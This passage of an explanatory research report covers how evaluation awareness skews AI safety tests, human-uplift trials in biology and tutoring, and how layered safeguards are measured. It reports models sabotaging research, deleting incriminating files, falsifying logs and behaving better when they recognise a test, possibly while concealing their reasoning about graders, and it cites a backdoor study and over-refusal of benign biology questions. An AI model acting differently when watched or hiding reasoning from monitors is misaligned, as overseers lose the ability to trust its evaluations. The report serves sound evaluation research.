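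This is a pessimistic reading. It uses the largest of several results, which tends to exaggerate an effect, and most of the directions raised the rate to only 1–5% or left it at zero. The calculation also assumes that suppression returned recognition to Sonnet 4's level and no lower. Sonnet 4.5 differs from Sonnet 4 in many ways besides its safety training, so the "direct effect" includes the effects of those differences too.

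The result also depends on the test. In 50 situations that tempted models to sabotage research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but it remarked every time that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed its recognition of the test, it misbehaved only a few percent of the time. In a test involving financial crimes, it did not misbehave even with recognition suppressed.

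Anthropic also suppressed test recognition in an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour increased more than it did in the final version. It concluded that recognition explains some of the improvement during training, but that the model's behaviour also improved independently of recognition. The mixed results support this conclusion better than the view that recognition explains all of the improvement or none of it.

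Anthropic has reported smaller effects in newer models. Its Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on tests significantly more than earlier models did, but that recognising them had so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

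Researchers can also raise recognition by telling a model that it is in a test. *Value Leakage* (2026), a paper on how models' own values bias their answers, added such a notice to every prompt. The models mentioned testing more often and their bias fell greatly. The paper treats this as evidence that silent recognition is unlikely to drive the bias, because the notice would have made no difference if the models had already recognised the test. This check is easy to run and needs no access to the model's internals. However, the notice also implies that someone is looking for bad behaviour, so it may work partly as an instruction to behave well.

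A model that recognises tests more often does not always behave better. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a test in which a model can give a safety board a false copy of its earlier answers. During capability training, the model reasoned more and more about how it was being graded, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

What a model thinks a test is for may matter more than whether it recognises the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the open model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. An experiment that suppresses both kinds of recognition together could therefore hide two opposite effects.

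### Does suppression damage the model?

If a model misbehaves after its recognition of the test is suppressed, the intervention may have damaged its judgement. Strong interventions can cause damage. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty answers when they pushed it hard along a direction linked to recognition.

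Anthropic's best reply is a control experiment in which it altered ten random directions in Sonnet 4.5 with the same strength, and the model never misbehaved in the honeypots. Anthropic also excluded garbled answers. This makes general damage an unlikely explanation, but more specific damage remains possible. In one honeypot, the altered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it first, which is unusual when a model misbehaves of its own accord. Anthropic suggests that the model may have carried out every available action without considering the ethics, or that its reasoning had deteriorated somewhat.

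Suppression may also remove something useful. A model that suspects a test may be responding to signs of manipulation, which also appear when a real person tries to misuse it. Anthropic raised this possibility for Opus 4.6. If so, the model would keep much of this protection in real use, and suppression would make its behaviour look worse than it is. Mowshowitz replied that this should not be very hard to test. For example, researchers could replay real attempts at misuse and check whether the model refuses them for the same reasons.

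### Recognition that the model does not mention

Suppose a model mentions the test in 20% of runs. It may also have recognised the test in many of the other 80% without mentioning it.

Heidari and colleagues compared what six open models wrote about being tested with the models' internal activity. In every model, a simple measure of that activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary chats better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test prompts contained no sign that it had recognised the test, and the internal measure barely predicted which answers contained one. The test prompts also differed from the chats in topic, style and length, so the measure may have picked up those differences as well as recognition, although the researchers had derived it from pairs of prompts matched on all three.

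A model that recognises a test without saying so can bias a split in either direction. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in 16.6% of runs, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked the models directly whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models. Some of the increase may therefore come from Sonnet 4.5 mentioning what older models noticed but didn't mention. In that case, recognition rose less than the rate of remarks did, and may explain less of the improvement.

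In other cases, a model may stop mentioning that it recognises a test. OpenAI compared o3 at the end of its capability training with the released version in a test that tempts a model to falsify a log. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the released model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader.

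A model can recognise a test without saying so, and one way to detect this is to train it to behave in a noticeable way when it thinks it is being evaluated. In *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute studied models that other researchers had trained to believe they should add type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, when someone was evaluating them. Extra type hints show that the model has recognised the test, even if it never mentions it. This is useful for checking other ways of measuring recognition, but it works only in models trained this way.

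Some evaluators have responded by refusing to draw conclusions. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it withheld the full results of its blackmail and framing tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of another Anthropic model for a similar reason.

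### Tests that resemble real use

Testers can make their scenarios more believable. Anthropic removed some of the least plausible scenarios from its automated tests of Sonnet 4.5, and recognition scores were about 25% higher without this filter. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Still, Hobbhahn worries that every such method might only make recognition harder to detect.

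A more promising approach starts from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then counted how often the replies contained any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

To see how recognisable these replays were, the researchers showed complete records to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. It classified 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 99–100% of runs from conventional tests. This measures whether a model can detect a test when asked, not whether the tested model recognised it during the run. But the result for conventional tests shows that a recent model can reach the 97% recognition rate required by the pessimistic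 explanation of the Apollo and OpenAI results.

The replays correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 categories of forbidden content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold between releases, compared with 7 for tests that used prompts chosen for their difficulty. For GPT-5.4, though, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The largest error was in forecasting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, mostly because the replay software did not match the real service closely enough.

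A developer could estimate the effect of safety training by replaying the same conversations with the model from before training and the model from after. Test recognition would stay near its ordinary level in both versions, so the difference between them would be close to the effect in real use, and the developer would not need to alter the model's internals.

Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show how much the type of test can matter. According to the LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, Astra never exploited a honeypot that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited most of the time, but in at least half of the runs it reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as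 Sol. This is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the honeypot result suggests. The two tests measure different behaviour, so the gap between their results can't be used to estimate how much recognising the test affected Astra's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

Replays work less well for agents that use tools, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When they gave that model the original records, the matching code and other aids, a GPT-5.4 judge no longer did better than chance at telling simulated runs from real ones.

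Rare harms are harder to test for, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Developers still have to invent extreme situations to study such failures, and models recognise those tests most easily.

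## What have randomised trials with people found?

Attack tests only examine the model's answer, but for most kinds of misuse a person still has to understand that answer, act on it and succeed. In a randomised trial with people, researchers randomly decide who gets an AI system or a safeguard, then compare what the groups manage to do.

The effect of having AI and the effect of a safeguard require different comparisons. Let N be the share of people who succeed at a harmful task without AI, U the share who succeed with an unprotected model, and S the share who succeed with the same model protected. Then:

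uplift from the unprotected model = U − N

reduction from the safeguard = U − S

uplift that remains = S − N

The first quantity is the sum of the other two. Suppose N is 6%, U is 14% and S is 8%. The unprotected model adds 8 percentage points, the safeguard removes 6 of them, and 2 remain.

### A tutor with and without a safeguard

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomised the safeguard itself. The harm was that students may learn less if a chatbot does their work. Nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey took part during mathematics lessons. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised problems and sat an exam on similar problems without help.

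Each class belonged to one of three groups for the practice period. One group had only books and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and resembled ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with hidden instructions to give hints instead of answers. Its instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives these results, adjusted for students' previous grades and other differences:

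| Group | Practice score (out of 1) | Exam score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| Guarded tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost the same as without AI. So the safeguard made the tool more useful during practice and prevented about 0.050 of the 0.054 drop in exam scores.

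The size of that benefit is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.10. The real interval is probably somewhat narrower, because both chatbot groups share a comparison group. The nearly 1,000 students were in only about fifty classes, and classmates share a teacher and a classroom. Bastani and colleagues allowed for this in the standard errors.

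The trial would have been much less informative with only two of its three groups. Comparing only the guarded tutor with no AI would have shown almost no effect on exam results, without revealing that the safeguard prevented a loss. Comparing only the two chatbots would have shown that the safeguard helped, but not that students who had it did about as well as those without AI.

The trial didn't test the parts of the safeguard separately. GPT Tutor withheld answers and also had the correct solutions, whereas GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each problem. Students who used GPT Base might therefore have done worse on the exam because it misled them, or because they relied on it instead of thinking. Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation. GPT Base's errors of logic greatly reduced its benefit on the practice problems, but made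 no significant difference to its effect on the matching exam problems. A trial could test this directly by giving some classes a chatbot that has the correct solutions but no instruction to withhold them.

Students also misjudged the effect. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it. Surveying the students would not have revealed the harm from GPT Base or the limits of GPT Tutor as a remedy.

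### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured the uplift from AI in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, but did not test a safeguard. Their organisation, Active Site, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, their five tasks resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease.

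Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

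Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them.

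AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The comparison of all participants is safer for a causal claim because people dropped out after random assignment, so those who remained in the two groups may no longer be alike. Almost equal numbers left, 13 from the AI group and 12 from the internet group, but possibly for different reasons.

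The chatbots often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may have been unable to spot these errors. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the chatbots had helped them, while the internet group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

### How much could safeguards have prevented?

A trial with the safeguards off can limit how much they could have prevented. Suppose a perfect filter blocks every useful answer, so that its users have only the internet. Their success rate falls from U to N. If R is the uplift ratio, U / N, the relative reduction is:

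largest possible reduction = (U − N) / U = 1 − 1/R

At the pooled estimate of 1.42, a perfect filter would have prevented about 30% of the successes among people with AI. The rest would have happened with the internet alone. At the top of the interval, 2.62, the filter would have prevented about 62%. If the true ratio was 1 or less, it would have prevented none.

This limit assumes that the filter leaves people no worse off than those who never had AI. That could be false if people waste days trying to get past the filter. The model also keeps its refusal training when the classifiers are switched off, so the trial puts an upper limit on what the classifiers could have prevented but may understate what all the safeguards could have prevented together.

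The limit also applies only to these tasks, these people and the models of mid-2025. If a later model made novices ten times as likely to succeed, a perfect filter could prevent 90% of their successes. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from advanced models. The models in their trial are now more than a year old, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a chatbot to examine. People may since have learned to use chatbots better. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and AI might help more or less with those steps.

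### Larger gains on a computer

A study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found much more uplift with models from about the same time. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet on seven of eight sets of problems. On one test about human pathogens, the average score was 0.413 with AI and 0.104 without. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which the study had experts' scores.

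The abstract states that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%.

The design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten people without a science or engineering background did most of the question-and-answer tasks, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed order. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability, but ten people is a small sample, even if each answers many questions. They could also learn something from the AI on one task that helps them on the next task without it, which would make the measured uplift too small. Another 47 people did coding tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. There seem to have been four such tasks, so each combination of task and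 condition would have had about six people. Zhang and colleagues say they assigned this second group at random, but with so few people per combination, one or two unusually good programmers could change the result.

These weaknesses probably don't explain the whole difference from the laboratory trial. A chatbot can answer a question by itself, and chatbots working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some of the measured uplift may consist of people copying answers. In the laboratory, participants with a correct answer still had weeks of practical work to do. The one exception among the computer tasks was the task for which participants received the scientific paper it was based on. Those with AI scored slightly lower on it than those without (0.534 and 0.582). Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper removed the need to search the literature, which may be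 where AI would have helped most.

The study's finding about safeguards is harder to interpret. Its abstract says 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty obtaining information despite the safeguards, but in the body of the paper, that figure is the share who gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". Participants who didn't mention difficulty may have had none, or may not have thought it worth writing down. Many of the problems were also useful for legitimate research, so a developer may have intended its model to answer them.

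Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations. Their study can't establish this, because nobody in it used an unprotected model. If people with unprotected models would also have been right 17% of the time, the safeguards did nothing, but if they would have been right 30% of the time, the safeguards lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points. The result shows that considerable uplift remained on these tasks (S − N in the notation above), which is a good reason for concern by itself.

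They also propose that a plausible but wrong answer may deter people more than a refusal, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere. A safeguard that gave such answers could push people's success rate below the rate with the internet alone, in which case the limit of 1 − 1/R would no longer hold. It would also mislead any legitimate researcher who triggered it by accident.

### How many people a trial needs

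Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Active Site planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. The actual rates were far lower than planned, and lower than experts had forecast. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

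A trial of a safeguard would face the same difficulty. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed with an unprotected model and a safeguard halves this to 3.3%. For a conventional significance threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, the number of people in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.033, n is about 670, so a trial with two groups would need about 1,340 people. The smaller group at Active Site had 76 people. With two groups of that size, the chance of detecting the halving would be at most about 15%. Researchers would expect five successes without the safeguard and two or three with it, a difference that often arises by chance. Researchers who found no significant difference would learn very little about whether the safeguard worked.

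Rarer harms need larger trials. When p₁ is small and the safeguard halves it, the formula simplifies to roughly 47 / p₁ people per group. For a harm that happens to one person in 10,000, each group would need about 470,000 people, of whom about 47 would be expected to be harmed without the safeguard. That is too many people for an eight-week laboratory trial.

Researchers can instead measure a more common intermediate result, such as how many steps of a procedure people complete. A score that every participant receives, like the exam result in the Turkish trial, also provides much more information per person than a rare success. Using these measures requires the extra assumption that a safeguard which lowers the intermediate result also lowers the harm. A filter that stopped novices from finishing the early steps might make no difference to the few people capable of finishing the last one.

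### Testing whether a difference is small enough

A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that there is no effect. To support a claim that any difference is small enough to be harmless, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider harmless. The usual method, called two one-sided tests, then checks whether the data rule out a larger difference in both directions. With a significance threshold of 0.05, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

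In the Active Site trial, the difference in completing the core tasks was −1.4 percentage points, with an approximate 90% interval from −7.6 to +4.9. If the researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 3 points was acceptable, they could not have claimed that the models were harmless by this standard, because an increase of 4 points was still compatible with the data. Only the upper end of the interval matters for a safety claim, because the concern is that a chatbot makes people better at producing viruses.

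In Turkey, the guarded tutor's effect on exam scores, compared with no AI, was −0.004, with a 90% interval from about −0.025 to +0.017. If Bastani and colleagues had decided before the trial to treat differences within 0.03 as negligible, they could have claimed that students with the tutor did about as well as students without AI. Choosing that margin after seeing the interval would not support the claim, because a researcher can always find a margin wide enough to contain the interval.

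Showing that two success rates are about the same can take even more people than showing that they differ. If the true success rate were 6.6% both with a protected model and without AI, researchers would need about 1,170 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the rates were within 3 percentage points of each other.

### Designing a trial of a safeguard

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions for measuring uplift: people working without AI, AI working alone, and people working with AI. The AI-alone condition would help interpret results like those of Scale AI and SecureBio, because it shows when participants merely pass on what the model produces. To measure a safeguard as well, researchers would have to give some of the people working with AI the model with the safeguard and others the same model without it.

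When a trial compares a protected model with an unprotected one, the two versions can look identical, so participants don't know which one they have, at least until the model refuses a request. This is an advantage over comparing AI with no AI, where participants always know whether they have a chatbot and their expectations can affect how hard they work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving all groups the same interface apart from the AI. It also advises researchers to track what participants actually use, and to base the main analysis on the group each person was assigned to, even if some of them broke the rules.

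In Active Site's trial, four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies, and several considered this a common problem. Another problem is that companies change their models during a study. One expert had begun to see many more refusals from what was supposedly the same model. In a trial of a safeguard, such a change could alter the safeguard itself. If the change affects everyone at the same time, the comparison remains fair, but the result applies to a mixture of versions. Paskov and colleagues therefore suggest that developers keep fixed versions available to researchers.

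Researchers also have to decide whether participants may switch tools. Active Site blocked models from all but three companies. If a safeguard trial does the same, people the safeguard stops can only turn to the internet, so the trial measures the safeguard's direct effect without displacement to other chatbots. Letting every group also use an open model that people can already download would give a more realistic estimate. Running the trial both ways would show how much of the effect displacement removes, but it would need more participants.

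Choosing the task may be the hardest part. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking how well results on one such task predict results on others before relying on it. Harmless tasks create a further problem in safeguard trials, because a filter that works correctly should allow them. Researchers could retrain the filter to block the substitute task, but then they would be testing a slightly different filter. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers also usually cannot recruit the people they are most worried about, and that the students or professionals who take part instead may have different motives and persistence.

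The two methodological papers also differ on how strong the evidence should be. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% power at the usual threshold of 0.05, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims, because early false positives could mislead a young field. For a safeguard that halves a 6.6% success rate, the formula above gives these numbers:

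| Significance threshold | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | about 670 |
| 0.05 | 95% | about 1,120 |
| 0.005 | 80% | about 1,140 |
| 0.005 | 95% | about 1,700 |

Which error is worse depends on the claim. In a test of whether an unprotected model is dangerous, the worse error is missing a real effect, so high statistical power matters. When a developer claims that its safeguard works, the worse error is reporting an effect that doesn't exist, so a strict significance threshold suits that claim better.

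The size of the effect matters even more. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning for the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. A trial needs only about 53 people per group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 33% with 95% power, and Active Site's trial had more. Its result is therefore fairly good evidence against a fivefold uplift on the core tasks, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

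Some researchers measure uplift as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, and treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has given people an entirely new ability. In a small trial, an infinite ratio can occur by chance. If 1% of people could complete a task without AI, a group of 76 people without AI would have no successes about 47% of the time, and a single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite. Reporting both rates with their confidence intervals would prevent this false alarm.

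Both papers recommend preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their main outcome and analysis before collecting data. This prevents them from trying many outcomes and reporting the one that makes a safeguard look best. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep access-controlled registers for studies whose methods would be dangerous to publish. An independent reviewer could still check whether a developer had changed its outcome or margin after seeing the results.

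## When safeguards overlap, which one did the work?

Developers seldom rely on a single safeguard. A request for help with a toxin may have to get past a classifier that checks the request, the model's refusal training and another classifier that checks the answer. Engineers call this layered protection, or defence in depth. A test that switches off all the layers together measures their joint effect. Developers also want to know what each layer contributes, because every layer costs money and may block harmless requests.

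### How the layers' misses combine

Suppose each of two layers misses 10% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get through. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through, so the second layer adds no protection.

Many pairs of layers will be in between, because some attacks are hard for any layer to catch. Imagine 1,000 attacks, 100 of them from skilled attackers. Each layer misses 55% of the skilled attacks and 5% of the other 900, which is 55 + 45 = 100 misses, or 10% overall. Of the 100 attacks that get past the first layer, the second misses 55% of the 55 skilled ones and 5% of the other 45, or 32.5 on average. So 3.25% of all attacks get through both layers, more than three times the 1% expected if misses were independent overall, even though the layers miss attacks independently within each group.

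If both layers miss a share p of attacks and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

In the example, ρ is 0.25. A correlation of only 0.1 would still raise the share from 1% to 1.9%.

The error from assuming that safeguards fail independently grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail at once in one of ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, they all fail at once 10% of the time, and the single technique is better.

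Dung and Mai then examined seven techniques for making AI systems safe and seven conditions that might defeat several of them at once. One condition is that developers are unwilling or unable to use techniques that make a system much more expensive or less capable. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though to differing degrees. They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Because Dung and Mai reasoned about shared weaknesses and did not measure joint failures, their analysis gives a reason to distrust the figure of one in ten billion but no replacement for it.

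They recommend that researchers often favour a technique with different weaknesses over one that fails less often. Suppose the existing layer misses 10% of attacks. If a second layer misses only 5%, but the first also misses all of those, 5% of attacks still succeed. If the second layer instead misses 20%, independently of the first, only 2% succeed.

### Common-cause failure

Nuclear engineers have dealt for decades with common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several safeguards. A plant may have two emergency pumps so that one can take over from the other, but a flood or a repeated maintenance mistake can disable both. Aircraft designers face the same problem. Some aircraft have three copies of parts of their control systems so that two can outvote a faulty one, but this doesn't help if all three contain the same software error.

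A standard way to model this is the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables all the copies. If each of two pumps fails with probability q, then approximately:

P(both fail) = β × q + [(1 − β) × q]²

The first term is the chance that a common cause disables both pumps, and the second is the chance that they fail together from separate causes. If q is 1 in 1,000 and β is 10%, both pumps fail about once in 10,000 cases, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the common cause, so a third identical pump would hardly reduce it.

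Engineers estimate such parameters from records of past failures, which can be scarce. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, used records from American nuclear plants for 2006 to 2020. Only five plants had two or more of a certain type of turbine-driven backup pump, and their records showed no common-cause failures and at most one independent failure. The estimates for those pumps therefore stayed at or close to the values the analysts had assumed before looking at the data.

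An AI developer can collect data on joint failures much faster by running every layer on the same attacks, including those another layer has already stopped. But attackers can search for an input that gets past every layer and then reuse it, so a β estimated from a fixed list of attacks may be far too low.

### Removing a layer, adding one, and testing every combination

The usual way to find out what a layer contributes is to remove it and see how many more attacks succeed. Testers can also add it to an unprotected model and see how many fewer succeed. The two methods can give completely different answers, as in this invented example:

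| Layers in force | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| A only | 10% |
| B only | 8% |
| A and B | 8% |

Layer A stops only attacks that layer B also stops. Removing A from the full system therefore leaves the attack success rate unchanged, although adding A to the unprotected model lowers it by 30 percentage points. A factorial design tests all four combinations: neither layer, A alone, B alone, and both. It measures both of these effects and the interaction, which is how much one layer's effect depends on whether the other is present.

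| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction when added first | 30 points | 32 points |
| Reduction lost when removed from the full system | 0 points | 2 points |
| Shapley average | 15 points | 17 points |

The Shapley average, also used to divide credit among developers, is here the mean of the two figures above it. A's 15 points don't match the effect of any actual change to the system, because adding A prevents either 30 points or none.

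A developer deciding whether to keep paying for A needs to know how much removing it would raise the attack success rate, including when B is ineffective. If B is ineffective 10% of the time, perhaps because attackers have found a way past it, removing A would raise the success rate by 30 points during those periods, or 3 points on average. This assumes that whatever defeats B does not also defeat A.

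Layers can also depend on each other. Closing the accounts of people who misuse a model may achieve little without identity checks to stop them from opening new ones, and those checks may achieve little if the developer never closes an account. If we measured how much risk rises when each safeguard is removed and added the two results, we would count the same reduction twice. The same happens when two developers' safeguards work only together.

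Each extra layer doubles the number of combinations of safeguards that could be switched on or off. Five layers have 32 combinations and ten have 1,024, so developers often test only a few. For example, Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers measured how much protection the classifiers added to a model that already had refusal training.

### When the provider has already blocked the request

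An added safeguard can easily get credit for blocking that happened before it acted. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) studied this with biology questions. Some were dual-use, meaning that the answers could help either legitimate research or someone planning harm. Each request first went to the model provider's service, which could refuse it. If it didn't, the model drafted an answer, and an added controller could allow the answer, attach a warning, remove parts of it or refuse.

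The main experiment combined two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three controllers. Two controllers were language models acting as moderators, one from the Claude family and one from the Gemini family. The third used fixed rules that looked for features such as numbered steps and exact quantities. Mahato tested all six combinations on 47 matched sets of prompts, each with a benign and a dual-use version, and calculated the selectivity:

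selectivity = share of dual-use prompts stopped or altered − share of benign prompts stopped or altered

A system that blocks everything has a selectivity of zero. Before collecting the data, Mahato set two conditions for passing. Selectivity had to be reliably above zero, and the system could interfere with no more than 20% of ordinary biology questions from a separate benchmark, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

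Two of the six combinations passed, both with Opus 4.5. They look like two successful safeguards until one compares them with the provider's refusals alone:

| Opus 4.5 with | Dual-use prompts affected | Benign prompts affected | Selectivity | Added by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's refusals only | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | +55.3 points | |
| Gemini moderator | 47 of 47 | 23 of 47 | +51.1 points | −4.3 points |
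| Rule-based controller | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | +55.3 points | 0.0 points |

The provider had refused every dual-use prompt before it reached a controller. The Gemini moderator allowed every Opus answer for which it returned a valid decision. It made the result slightly worse because it returned malformed output for two benign prompts, which the study's rules counted as interference.

Neither controller could have increased selectivity when no dual-use prompts were left to stop, so the figure of 0.0 does not show that the rule-based controller is useless. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the provider refused none of the matched prompts, the Gemini moderator added 6.4 points and the rule-based controller added 2.1. The lower confidence bounds were −12.8 and −17.0, so the experiment could not establish that either controller helped there.

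An earlier, exploratory part of the study also suggests that a controller can help when requests reach it. The Claude moderator achieved a selectivity of 59.6 points on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 27.7 on OpenAI's o4-mini, and the providers again refused none of the matched prompts. The o4-mini figure is fragile because it was 57.4 points before Mahato applied a stricter statistical correction, which changed the moderator's threshold.

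For someone deciding whether to add a controller to Opus 4.5 as its provider currently runs it, the right comparison is with the current service alone. Dividing credit between the controller and the provider's refusals would also require testing the controller without those refusals, which the study did not do. Suppose the rule-based controller would have had a selectivity of 40 points by itself, and the unprotected model had zero. The controller's Shapley share would average its gain on the unprotected model and its gain on the current service. That is ½ × 40 + ½ × 0, or 20 points, even though adding the controller to the current service does not improve selectivity.

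### Legitimate requests that the system refused

Of the two successful combinations, the one with the Gemini moderator interfered with 3.7% of ordinary biology questions and the one with the rules interfered with none. But both stopped or altered almost half of the matched sets' benign prompts, which more closely resembled the dual-use prompts. The pass criteria set a limit on interference only for the ordinary questions.

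Mahato then tried both combinations on 104 new pairs of prompts, each with one benign prompt. Both exceeded the 20% limit on interference with benign prompts. The system with the Gemini moderator interfered with 42 (40.4%) and the one with the rules with 31 (29.8%).

The provider alone refused 31 of the benign prompts. A controller that acts later cannot reverse a refusal, so even a perfect one would have exceeded the limit. Blaming the rule-based controller for these refusals would be the same mistake as crediting it for the provider's selectivity.

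This time, 12 of the 104 prompts that the system should have refused got past the provider. The rules caught three of them and interfered with none of the 73 benign prompts that also got through, while the Gemini moderator caught none of the 12. The rules therefore made a small but real contribution in this sample. The 95% confidence interval for their 25% catch rate runs from about 5% to 57%, and even that is probably too narrow because the prompts came from 30 handwritten questions and their variants and are not fully independent.

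### What the study left open

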